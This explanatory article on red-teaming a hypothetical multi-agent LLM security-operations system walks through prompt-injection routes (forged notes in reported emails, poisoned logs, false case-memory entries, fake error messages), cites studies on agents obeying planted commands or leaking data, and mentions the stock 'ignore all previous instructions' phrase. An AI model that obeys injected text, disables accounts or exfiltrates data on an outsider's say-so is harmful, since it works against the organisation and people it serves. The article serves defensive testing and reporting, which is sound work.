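# Red-teaming a multi-agent LLM security system: reporting findings, fixing the serious ones and justifying the risk that remains

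## The system under test and what can go wrong in it

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Companies have used red teams against their computer networks for decades, and now also use them against systems built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these systems do security work themselves, such as sorting alerts, searching logs and shutting off accounts that a thief may have taken over. The red team gives the system's owner a list of attacks that worked, and the owner must decide which weaknesses to fix first and how much of the remaining risk to accept. To make those decisions, the owner needs to understand something of how the system works and why an outsider's text can steer it.

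### Agents and orchestrators

On its own, an LLM takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM that acts through tools, such as a log search or a command that disables an account. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, also count the surrounding tools, memory and messaging protocols as part of the agent. Most agents run in a loop, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes step by step. The model reasons about the task, calls a tool and receives the result as text, which is added to its input for the next round. The owner's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the tool fetched from the outside world all end up in one sequence of text.

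In a multi-agent system, one agent often serves as the orchestrator, which divides the work, passes tasks to specialist agents and combines their results. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) points out that only the orchestrator has the full view. That limits what an attacker gains by hijacking a specialist, but it makes the whole system depend on one agent. The orchestrator chooses which agent acts next based partly on status reports and error messages, and *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that a false error message is enough to redirect the work. Many systems also have a shared memory, which one agent writes to and others read days later.

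Consider an invented system that a security company runs for several customers. It has four agents.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Alerts, logs, and emails that employees report as suspicious | Summarise each case for the orchestrator |
| Investigator | Questions from the orchestrator, and the logs | Query logs |
| Orchestrator | The other agents' reports, and a shared case memory | Assign tasks, write to the case memory, close alerts |
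| Response agent | Tasks from the orchestrator | Isolate machines, disable accounts |

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows it.

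In SQL injection, the older attack in the article's title, an attacker enters database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far and processes a stranger's text in the same way as the owner's. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a comparable fix for prompt injection, and advises owners to treat it as a lasting risk.

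Developers label each stretch of text as coming from the owner, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of those labels. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran the classifiers on text whose style contradicted its label. In one model, when passages sounded like the model's own reasoning but were labelled as user input, the classifiers gave an 85% probability that they were reasoning and a 2% probability that they were user input. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the classifiers found the least to 70% where they found the most. Training can push the success rate of known attacks close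 to zero, but it has not given models a reliable boundary between text from different sources.

### Why security work is a hard case

Security teams have good reason to want agents. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes operations centres with so many alerts that analysts can often investigate only a few. But attackers write much of what the agents would have to read. For example, a log entry may contain a username that an intruder tried or a web address that an intruder requested.

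Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that this gives attackers an easy way to get messages to the model. A poisoned web page works only if an agent visits it, but the request that carries an intrusion is logged regardless, along with any message inside it. They planted such messages in synthetic logs and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, play the analyst. A blunt command to ignore all previous instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. Forged notes from security staff got 68% of malicious entries labelled harmless when the prompt had no defences. Summaries were even more vulnerable. With forged formatting in the log, 96% of them left out or played down the attack, and 38% did so even when the model had to choose from fixed templates. A current model would probably do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to a system in use today. The weakness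 of summaries is more worrying because a multi-agent system depends on them.

The agents also hold powers that an attacker would want to use. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models the tools to run commands on cloud infrastructure and had them read logs that contained planted "fixes". The test software intercepted every command before it could do damage. The models issued the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86% (Llama 3.3 70B). Devstral 2 cited the log as its justification. An instruction not to carry out any fixes brought seven of the eight models below 2%, but an agent whose whole job is to respond cannot work under that instruction.

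Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that, according to the cryptocurrency exchange, the thieves used one of its internal AI tools on the way to stealing the money.

### How one instruction travels

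Suppose an attacker wants to lock a customer's finance director out of the network. The attacker sends an employee a clumsy phishing email that also contains a note, written as if by a security team, that the director's account is compromised and needs disabling. The employee reports the email. In the invented system, the intake agent reads it and writes a summary for the orchestrator, reporting a phishing attempt and recommending that the director's compromised account be disabled. The orchestrator creates a task, and the response agent disables the account.

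Only the intake agent read the outsider's email. It sent a report to the orchestrator, which then gave the response agent a task. The damage happened in the intake agent's summary, which presented the outsider's claim as a report from another agent. Triedman and colleagues call it laundering when an attacker's requests come out looking like "trusted outputs of trusted agents". In their tests of three open-source frameworks, a malicious web page got the system to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models. Such attacks could work even where the individual agents resisted ordinary injection.

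Access controls do not necessarily prevent data leaks. Naik and colleagues planted a single record in the public part of an employee database and waited for a user with full privileges to ask a harmless question. The data agent read the record, fetched private social security numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to email them out. A third agent then sent the email. The controls had worked as designed, because that user was entitled to the numbers. Four of the five models tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack.

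The clearest evidence on the summary itself comes from coding agents, which compress long conversations into a note and then work from it. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared the summarising parts of nine such programs. Five of them turn the conversation into plain text before summarising it, with the speaker's name typed in front of each message. In those five, a planted line with a forged speaker's name appeared in the summary as the user's own instruction 87% to 100% of the time. The figure was 0% in the other four, which keep the speaker's identity in a separate data field, so the outcome depended on the software around the model. An orchestrator that receives its reports as plain text plausibly has the same problem. Summaries can also mislead without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that ordinary summaries and memory notes often omit the remark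 that a claim is unverified, and that other models then approve risky actions more readily.

Filters at the edge of the system miss attacks that pass between agents, because they inspect only what comes in from outside. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured a 31% success rate for injections between agents in a six-agent system. They used models from 2024 and took the highest rate among three of them for each type of attack, so the figure is on the high side.

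The Hacker News (2025) reported the same problem in a commercial product. The security company AppOmni tested the AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform many firms use for support tickets. A user with almost no privileges wrote a ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator had a summarising agent process the ticket, that agent called on a more powerful one, which copied the text of a restricted ticket to where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this situation, so its findings call for some caution, but it says ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, described it as intended and changed its documentation.

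### Four findings in the invented system

A red team attacks the invented system and reports four findings. A finding is one weakness with one cause, demonstrated by at least one successful attack.

- F1: text in a reported email leads the response agent to disable an account.
- F2: a false entry in the case memory leads the orchestrator to close later alerts as harmless.
- F3: the investigator's credential can read other customers' logs.
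- F4: the intake agent reveals part of its standing instructions.

F1 is the path the phishing email takes. David C relays a design rule that would forbid it: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The invented system breaks this rule indirectly, because anyone on the internet can send an email that, two messages later, becomes a task for an agent that can disable accounts.

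F2 lasts longer. The attacker needs to get a note into the memory only once, for example one saying that a certain server's odd traffic is routine maintenance, and the note then affects unrelated cases. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains why this is hard to catch afterwards. If the system discards a note's source when storing it, a later reader cannot recover the source from the wording, and so cannot tell outside data from authorised policy.

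F3 is an ordinary permissions mistake, and would be one even if a human analyst held the credential. How much F4 matters depends on what the owner used the instructions for. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that Amazon Web Services and the training organisation SANS consider instructions in a prompt mere suggestions, and that they see denying every action by default as the real control. An owner who followed that advice loses little when the instructions leak.

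### What red teaming adds to other tests

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In the one that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the paper that recounts this history, argues that red teaming in AI has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models and should cover the whole system, including the people and procedures around it. F1 supports this view, because a test of the intake agent's model alone would produce a bad summary but no disabled account.

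Other kinds of test would have found only some of the four problems. A benchmark scores every system on the same fixed set of tasks so that systems can be compared. The LogJack benchmark could show that a model tends to follow planted commands, but it would miss F2 because it contains nothing about this system's case memory. A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses, such as outdated software. It would probably miss F1, because every component there works as its makers intended. An auditor compares a system with written requirements. If one requirement is that each credential opens only one customer's logs, an auditor with a list of permissions could find F3 in an afternoon without attacking the system.

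A red team starts from something an attacker might want and looks for any way to get it. This approach is slow, its results are hard to compare between systems, and the team can miss problems that a scan would catch in minutes. Owners who can afford a red team therefore still need the cheaper tests.

### Weakness, threat and risk

A weakness is a property of the system. In F1, the weakness is that the response agent acts on tasks whose origin nobody has checked. A threat is someone or something that could exploit the weakness, such as a criminal who wants the finance director out of the way during a fraud. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish a failure mode, the specific mechanism by which a system can fail, from risk, which also includes probability and consequences.

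The same weakness can therefore carry very different risks. F1 matters a great deal to a bank whose staff receive targeted phishing emails every day, and much less to a customer that lets the response agent disable only guest accounts. A successful red-team attack proves that the weakness exists, but it is far weaker evidence about the threat, because the owner hired the team to attack and the test doesn't show how often anyone else will try.

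## From a successful attack to a finding

The red team ran more than 120 attempts against the invented system and reported four findings. Turning attempts into findings takes judgement, because one weakness can let in hundreds of differently worded attacks, and one email can exploit more than one weakness. The owner needs the short list of findings because nobody can plan repairs from a mass of transcripts, and the number of transcripts is a poor guide to how much needs repairing.

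### Attempts, techniques, causes and chains

An attempt is one run of one attack, which a judge (a person, a rule or a model) marks as a success or a failure. A success should count only if a real attacker could have produced it. *GPT-Red* (2026), an OpenAI paper on training a model to attack other models, warns that a model trained this way can cheat in many ways by editing parts of the run that a real attacker could not touch. Suppose the invented red team had typed its text directly into the orchestrator's task list. The response agent might well have disabled the account, but that would not be evidence for F1, because an outsider can only send email.

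The evidence should also come from what the system did. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how Tencent's open-source scanner AI-Infra-Guard does this. The scanner judges only the response, because it writes the malicious requests itself and their content proves nothing. To test whether an agent will fetch a web address that it should leave alone, the scanner puts a unique token at that address and confirms the weakness only if the token appears in the agent's reply. For F1, the equivalent evidence is whether the response agent has disabled a test account. Judges that have to interpret free text make more mistakes, which matters most when an owner compares two rounds of tests.

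*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a technique as a way of constructing the injected text and lists 34 of them, such as claiming authority or setting a fictional scene. In one test, an agent had to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. A line on the article's page, made to look like an error message, stated that the summary was blocked and that the agent should send a particular link instead, and the agent sent it.

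A technique describes the attacker's text, and a cause is the property of the system that the owner would have to change to make the attacks fail. Techniques and causes don't correspond one to one. A forged note from a security team and a fake error message are different techniques, but both could exploit F1's cause, and the forged note could also exploit F2's.

An attack chain combines several weaknesses to reach a result that none of them gives alone. In the invented system, an attacker could first use F2 to plant a note in the case memory that describes lockouts at this customer as part of an exercise, and then use F1 to lock out the finance director. The orchestrator would close the alert about the lockout, and the director might stay locked out for days. The report should describe the chain because its consequence is worse than that of either part, but the list of repairs doesn't need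 a fifth item for it, since fixing either F1 or F2 breaks the chain. F1 alone isn't a chain, even though it passes through three agents, because the intake agent's uncritical summary is only a step toward the damage and a single check before the response agent acts would stop the attack.

### One cause, one fix

Successful attacks belong to the same finding if one change to the system would stop them all, and to separate findings if stopping them takes separate changes.

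Software security arrived at much the same rule. The CVE Program (2016), the international effort that assigns identifiers to publicly known software flaws, proposed switching from counting by type of flaw to counting "independently fixable vulnerabilities". In the version of the rules quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code get one identifier. Products should get different identifiers if they don't share the code or if it is unclear whether they do. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* has separate sections on whether something is a vulnerability and on how identifiers are assigned. A red team also benefits from keeping those questions separate, because an argument about how to count can easily turn into an argument about whether there is a problem.

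The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary code. Suppose the phishing email from the invented attack works through two agents. One is the intake agent, as before. But the attacker has also put a short version of the note in the subject line, which the mail server copies into its log. The investigator reads that log and, like the intake agent, recommends disabling the finance director's account. Either report is enough to get the account disabled.

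These two attacks are one finding with two entry points. In both, the response agent takes down the account because it acts on a task whose origin nobody has checked. Checking the origin before the agent acts stops both routes. They also count as one finding under the CVE rule, because they share the faulty part. Someone who counts by agent would report two findings and probably propose two filters, one for emails and one for logs.

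Suppose the email also leads the orchestrator to write a false entry in the case memory. Checking the origin of the response agent's tasks does not fix this, because the orchestrator can close an alert without the response agent. The false entry is therefore a second finding, F2, even though the attacker sent only one email.

The answer depends on what counts as a fix. The useful cause is a part of the system that the owner can change, and whose change would also stop attacks the team hasn't thought of yet. Every injection can be traced back to the model's inability to separate data from instructions, but treating that as the cause would merge F1 and F2 into one finding that nobody knows how to fix. Treating a particular phrase as the cause would create a finding for every wording, and a filter that blocks one phrase stops only one attack.

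When a team attributes several attacks to one cause, it is partly predicting that one fix will stop them all. It can't know this until someone has made the change and repeated the attacks. If the team is unsure, recording separate findings seems safer. An owner can merge two records once a repair has dealt with both, but someone is likely to close a record that covers two problems after repairing only one.

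### Why the number of successful attacks misleads

Programs now write many of the attacks in a red-team exercise, and they produce many duplicates. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes one such program and counts unique combinations of a consequence, an injection method and an environment in which the attack worked. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison from that work between two ways of searching. A search that only refined existing attacks had a success rate of 45.5%, against 40.0% for a search that only looked for new ones. An owner who chose by success rate would have picked the first search, which found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while the second found 81.

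Even those 81 are not findings in the sense used here. If the red team got the finance director locked out once with a forged note and once with a fake error message, *ASPIRE*'s method would count two vulnerabilities, even though one check would fix both. The count is still a better guide than the number of successful attacks, because it doesn't grow every time the program rewords an attack.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PISmith* why attack programs repeat themselves. Such a program is often a language model that learns by trial and error. It writes a batch of injections for a task, receives a reward for each one that works, and shifts towards whatever did better than the batch's average. Against a strong defence nearly every injection fails, so the program copies the pattern of its few successes. Its attacks become more alike, which makes it less likely to find a different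 pattern, and eventually it stops exploring. To counter this, their tool, also called PISmith, adds a bonus for randomness whenever the variety of its output drops too low, and gives extra weight to rare successes.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked how attacks became less varied over three training runs. An attacking model, rewarded only for success, trained against a small defending model. After 24 updates, the average difference in content between attacks on the same goal had fallen to about 62% of its starting level, while success against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The variety did not fall steadily, and in two of the runs it rose at first. These attacks tried to make a chatbot answer forbidden requests, so they are related to the attacks on the invented system but not the same.

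Attack tools for agents also tend to rely on a few strategies. The tool in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) discovered seven strategies for prompt injection, but two of them supplied about 80% of its stored examples. OpenAI wanted its attacker, GPT-Red, to avoid settling on one style, but according to Damianakis and Psounis, it settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

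The duplicates do harm when an owner treats them as progress. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a November 2026 study by a team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. The team used PISmith and another published tool, RL-Hammer, to attack the same small model, Qwen3-4B, across 560 practice tasks. They then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested it against three attacks it had never seen.

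| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 385 of 560 (68.75%) | 187 of 560 (33.39%) |
| Working attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Working attacks per broken task | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, under the worst of the three new attacks | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks and found far more attacks, yet the model trained on those attacks was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to tools reusing the same trick across many tasks, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's job. Both tools have a safeguard meant to keep attacks varied, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

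The test used only 40 tasks, and the gap between the two models is eight tasks. The researchers picked these tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model, so the percentages describe known weak spots, not ordinary use. With so few tasks, the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 33 to 63% for the first model and 16 to 43% for the second. The result is more credible because the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team ran. Damianakis and Psounis also cite separate work in which adding attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

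The reason for this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. By the researchers' measure, both tools' attacks stopped adding much variety early on. That would explain why PISmith's extra attacks added little, but not why they left the model worse off than a smaller set did. Thousands of copies of one trick may teach a model to watch for it at the expense of others, or the two tools' attacks may have differed in some way besides variety.

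The researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack program an extra reward for finding a new technique that works. It then retrains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, fixed attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average for both small models. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries did better, succeeding on up to four of the same 40 vulnerable tasks (10%) on the three models tested against them. The defence did not make the agent less useful, as the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, up from 61.86% before retraining. Because PIPETTE changes both the retraining and the choice of attacks, these results cannot show how much the variety of attacks contributed on its own.

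An owner can make a similar mistake when judging defences. Damianakis and Psounis cite *ASPIRE*'s results for three defences. PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate the most but removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%.

F1 is based on 18 successful attempts. If the red team had run its program ten times as long, it might have had 180, but the owner would still need to make only one repair.

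### Weaknesses that appear only sometimes

Those 18 successes came from 60 attempts, a rate of 30%. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email may get an account disabled on one attempt and do nothing on the next. A developer who tries to reproduce F1 once will probably fail, and may close it as a fluke. The report should give the successes, the attempts and the rate, with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved the result.

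The Wilson interval suits this purpose. If the true success rate is p, the observed rate over n attempts will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. The 95% interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. For 18 successes in 60 attempts, the interval runs from about 20% to 43%. The simpler method taught in most introductory courses puts the observed rate into the formula for the standard error. It works tolerably here but fails when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. After 60 failures in a row, it gives an interval of zero width, even though 60 failures don't prove that the attack is impossible.

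An attacker cares less about the success rate for one email than about the chance that at least one of several emails gets through. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For F1 and ten emails, that is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%.

| Finding | Successes | Rate | 95% interval | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts |
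|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 18 of 60 | 30% | 20 to 43% | 97% |
| F2 | 9 of 60 | 15% | 8 to 26% | 80% |

F2 succeeds half as often as F1, but their chances of succeeding at least once in ten attempts are much closer. Even at the low end of F1's interval, an attacker who sends ten emails would have an 89% chance of at least one success. F3 succeeded every time, and an interval would add little because the outcome depends on a permission setting that anyone can look up. The success rate also matters less for F4, since instructions that have leaked once stay leaked.

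The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose the 60 attempts for F1 consisted of ten emails, each sent six times, and that three of the emails always worked and the other seven never did. The total would still be 18 of 60. An attacker who wrote one such email and sent it ten times would have a 30% chance of success, not the 97% the formula gives, and would reach 97% only by writing a new email each time. The interval would also be too narrow, because the team would have tested only ten different emails, not 60. A report should therefore state how many different attacks the team tried and how often it repeated each one.

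Real attackers can do better or worse than the formula. They can learn from their failures, which raises their chances with every attempt. But as Damianakis and Psounis point out, every failed attempt is also an opportunity to catch them. A company whose staff have already reported nine odd emails about the finance director may look at the tenth more carefully.

Success rates can also measure different things. Damianakis and Psounis report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds within a given number of attempts. AgentDojo's ready-made injection broke 10.4% of the scenarios for one of their models on the first attempt. Their own program, which has several hundred attempts per scenario and can revise failed ones, broke more than 70% of AgentDojo's scenarios. F1's 30% is a share of attempts, so comparing it with the 70% doesn't show that the invented system is safer.

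A rate can also overstate the attack's success if the team chooses what to count after seeing the results. A team that tries 20 emails three times each and reports the rate of the best one has partly selected for luck. It should pick the email first, then measure its success rate with fresh attempts. For a related reason, Tava calls the study's intervals nominal, because the decision to end training was made after looking at intermediate results.

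Suppose the team had tried another attack 60 times and failed every time. The attack could still have a small success rate. A conventional upper limit is the success rate p at which n failures in a row would have a probability of just 5%, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 failures, the 95% upper limit is about 5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent ten emails would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. To bring the limit down to 1%, the team would need 300 attempts with no successes. The limit would still apply only to the attack that the team tried.

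Even a single success in 200 attempts proves that the weakness exists, and sending email costs next to nothing. At half a percent per attempt, an attacker who sends 500 independent emails has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The finding belongs in the report with its rate of 1 in 200, so that the owner can weigh the consequence against the number of emails an attacker could plausibly send before someone noticed.

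### The finding record

A finding record gives the owner what they need to understand a weakness, reproduce it and hand it to someone who can fix it. The record for F1 might look like this.

| Field | Entry for F1 |
|---|---|
| Entry point | The body of an email that an employee reports as suspicious |
| Agents crossed | Intake agent, orchestrator, response agent |
| Permissions used | The response agent's right to disable accounts; the attacker needs no access |
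| Full trace | For each of the 60 attempts: the email, the intake agent's summary, the task, any command issued, and the state of the account afterwards |
| Versions and settings | Model version, instructions and tools of every agent on the test date; default randomness settings; case memory emptied before each attempt |
| Rate | 18 of 60 attempts (30%, 95% interval 20 to 43%) |
| Consequence | Observed: a disabled test account. Inferred: an outsider can lock out any employee whose account the response agent can disable, including the finance director |
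| Cause | The response agent acts on tasks whose origin nobody has checked |
| Proposed fix | Trace each task back to its source, and hold any that stem from an outsider's text until an analyst approves |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of the response agent, by name |

An attacker needs only an email address as an entry point, but the harm comes entirely from a permission the company gave its own agent. Restricting that permission can be a first step to reduce the damage before a proper repair is ready.

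The trace has to include the messages between agents, because the email and the disabled account alone would not show a developer that the error occurred in the intake agent's summary. It should also include the 42 failed attempts. In some of them, the intake agent may have recognised the forged note, and in others the orchestrator may have decided against a task. If one agent stopped most of the attempts, the system's safety depends heavily on that agent, and replacing its model could change the attack's success rate considerably.

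A trace of F1 also contains a working injection. Yang and colleagues assume that any text their scanner reads could be an attack on the scanner, and the same caution applies to red-team records. If the company asks an LLM to summarise its open findings, the email in F1's trace may well steer that model too.

The versions matter because a rate describes only the system as tested. A new model or a reworded instruction can change the rate even if the underlying cause stays the same. Emptying the case memory before every attempt keeps the attempts independent, as the interval calculation requires, but the live system's memory is never empty. For F2, which targets the memory, the record would have to describe the memory's contents.

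In the consequence field, the red team should separate what it saw from what it infers. It disabled a test account. It can reasonably infer from the response agent's permissions that the same attack would have disabled the finance director's account, but the owner should be able to check that inference. The severity score covers how bad the consequence is.

Separate fields for cause and fix let a reader check whether the fix addresses the cause. If the fix for F1 were "add the phrase to the email filter", the mismatch would be obvious. The owner field matters more in a multi-agent system than in other systems, because a different team may run each of the three agents F1 passes through, and each team can reasonably argue that another should have stopped the attack.

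Two frameworks from 2026 record much less. Each finding from AI-Infra-Guard's tests of running agents has a title, evidence, a risk type, a severity, a suggested remedy and the exact conversation turns that establish the weakness. This suits a tool that sends messages to an agent from outside, as a customer would, and cannot see which internal agents a message crossed or what caused the failure. The tool also stops looking for a type of weakness once it has confirmed one instance. This saves money when every message is charged for, but the record then contains no success rate and cannot distinguish an attack that works every time from one that happened to work once. Yang and colleagues say that some questions need many trials, but they reserve repeated trials for testing how well a model resists forbidden requests. F1 needs them too, even though it concerns the behaviour of a whole system.

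The other framework comes from the security company Dreadnode. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) lists the fields in the framework's record of a finding: severity, a score for how fully the target complied, the best attack prompt with the response, the attack method, tags linking the finding to published security standards, and a link to the full conversation. The framework lets a reviewer reclassify a finding and give reasons, then recalculates all the totals, which is worth copying. But the record has no field for the cause, the fix or the person responsible, and success rates appear only in summaries by type of attack.

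The missing cause affects the count of findings. Dheekonda and colleagues tested Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, with 68 harmful goals, and report 573 findings from 674 attacks. The same goal can appear many times because the program tried different methods and disguises on it. The results list 401 full successes, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must come from attacks that the model refused. The number of findings graded "low" is also 152. The headline success rate of 85% is 573 divided by 674; counting only full successes would make it 59.5%. Each attack averaged more than eleven trials, so neither figure is a success rate per trial.

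## What the report must say about coverage

The team has to report its coverage, meaning which attacks it tried, on which parts of the system, and what it left out. The four findings show the owner of the invented system where attacks worked, but not where the team looked. A team could have produced the same list by attacking every part of the system for a month or by sending phishing emails for an afternoon. The owner could be fairly confident about the remaining parts after the month of attacks, but would know almost nothing about them after the afternoon of phishing.

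### Scope and threat model

A threat model describes the attackers a test assumes, including what they can reach and know. The scope sets out which parts of the system the owner let the team attack, and for how long. Much of this has to be settled in advance. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a law firm's account of its own tests, lists test accounts, limits on data, forbidden actions and conditions for stopping. The firm then maps the agents' tools and permissions, and often finds at this stage that the system can do more than its makers intended.

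For the invented system, the statement might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attackers assumed | Criminals who can email the customers' employees |
| Access | Email, and network requests that leave log entries; for F3, the investigator's credential, lent by the owner |
| Knowledge | The agents' tools and permissions, but not their standing instructions |
| Language of the attacks | English |
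| Effort | Two testers for ten working days; 138 attempts |
| Excluded | Dishonest employees, stolen staff accounts, the supplier of the model |

The owner lent the team the credential, so F3 shows what the credential gives access to but not how an outsider would come to use it. The team should state this next to the finding because it is relevant to the severity.

Exclusions can be reasonable, such as when the owner has no right to let anyone attack its model supplier. But the report must give a reason for each one, so that readers can tell a legal limit from a shortage of time. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most AI experts overlook insiders and that most testing is in English only. A customer in Munich whose staff receive phishing emails in German would want to know if the system was tested only in English.

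The team's tools also limit what it can test. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, examines an open-source Microsoft program that automates attacks. PyRIT sends prompts to a single target and scores the text that comes back. It cannot test coordination between agents or observe which tools an agent calls, so PyRIT alone could not have demonstrated F1.

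### A table of links

The team should list the links it tested. A link is any path along which text or commands move from one part of the system to another. A list of the agents tested would not be enough, because F1 and F2 both cause harm through what agents pass on.

| Link | What crosses it | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emails → intake agent | Text from anyone on the internet | 125 attempts | F1, F2, F4 |
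| Alerts and logs → intake agent | Text an intruder can get logged | 10 attempts | No success |
| Intake agent → orchestrator | Case summaries | As part of F1 and F2 | False claims passed on |
| Orchestrator → response agent | Tasks | As part of F1 | F1 |
| Response agent → orchestrator | Status reports, errors | NOT TESTED | |
| Orchestrator ↔ case memory | Notes on cases | As part of F2 | F2 |
| Orchestrator → investigator | Questions | NOT TESTED | |
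| Investigator → log store | Queries under its credential | 3 queries | F3 |
| Log store → investigator | Query results | NOT TESTED | |
| Investigator → orchestrator | Reports | NOT TESTED | |

Three of the four untested links lead to or from the investigator, and nobody has checked whether text planted in a log can steer it. An owner who saw only the findings might conclude that the investigator's one problem is an overly broad permission. The response agent's status reports are also worth testing, since Triedman and colleagues redirected other systems with false error messages.

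A link marked "tested" may also have faced few attacks because earlier links stopped the rest. Suppose the traces show that the intake agent repeated the false claim in 24 of F1's 60 attempts, and that the response agent disabled the account in 18 of those 24. The attack succeeded in 30% of all attempts, but in 75% of those where the intake agent wrote a misleading summary. The later links faced only 24 attacks and stopped six of them. If the company switched to an intake model that let every forged note through, F1's success rate could rise towards 75%.

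A team can test a later link without first getting past the earlier ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) calls for tests of the dependencies between agents, and Huang (2025), its lead author, describes one that would fill a gap in the table. The team forges replies from an agent that the orchestrator manages, puts misleading information or instructions in them, and checks what the orchestrator does. A success would not yet be a finding, because an outsider cannot write those replies directly, but the owner would learn what happens if someone fools the investigator.

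### Why agents need testing together

A team should do some testing of each agent alone, because it takes fewer resources than testing the whole system and makes the cause of a failure easier to locate. But even combined, the results don't show how secure the system is.

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia describe six failure modes of multi-agent systems. The examples here apply them to the invented system.

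| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents build on another agent's error | The intake agent misreads a machine's name, and the response agent isolates the wrong machine |
| Communication failures | Meaning gets lost between agents | "Contained" refers to one email, but the orchestrator closes the whole case |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share blind spots | A forged note that fools the intake agent also fools the orchestrator |
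| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error until it looks like a consensus | The investigator repeats the orchestrator's suspicion instead of checking the logs |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent wrongly assumes what others know or do | The response agent acts as if the orchestrator had checked a task's origin |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue goals that conflict | An orchestrator scored on speed closes cases before the investigator finishes |

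Reid and colleagues left attackers out of their analysis, so these are failures that can happen by accident. An attacker can cause some of them on purpose, and F1 is close to the fifth. Monoculture also makes it unsafe to multiply the agents' failure rates, which is valid only if the agents fail independently. Suppose 40% of forged notes fool the intake agent and 40% would fool the orchestrator. If the agents failed independently, 16% would get past both. If both run on the same model, the notes that fool one will tend to fool the other, and the true figure could be close to 40%.

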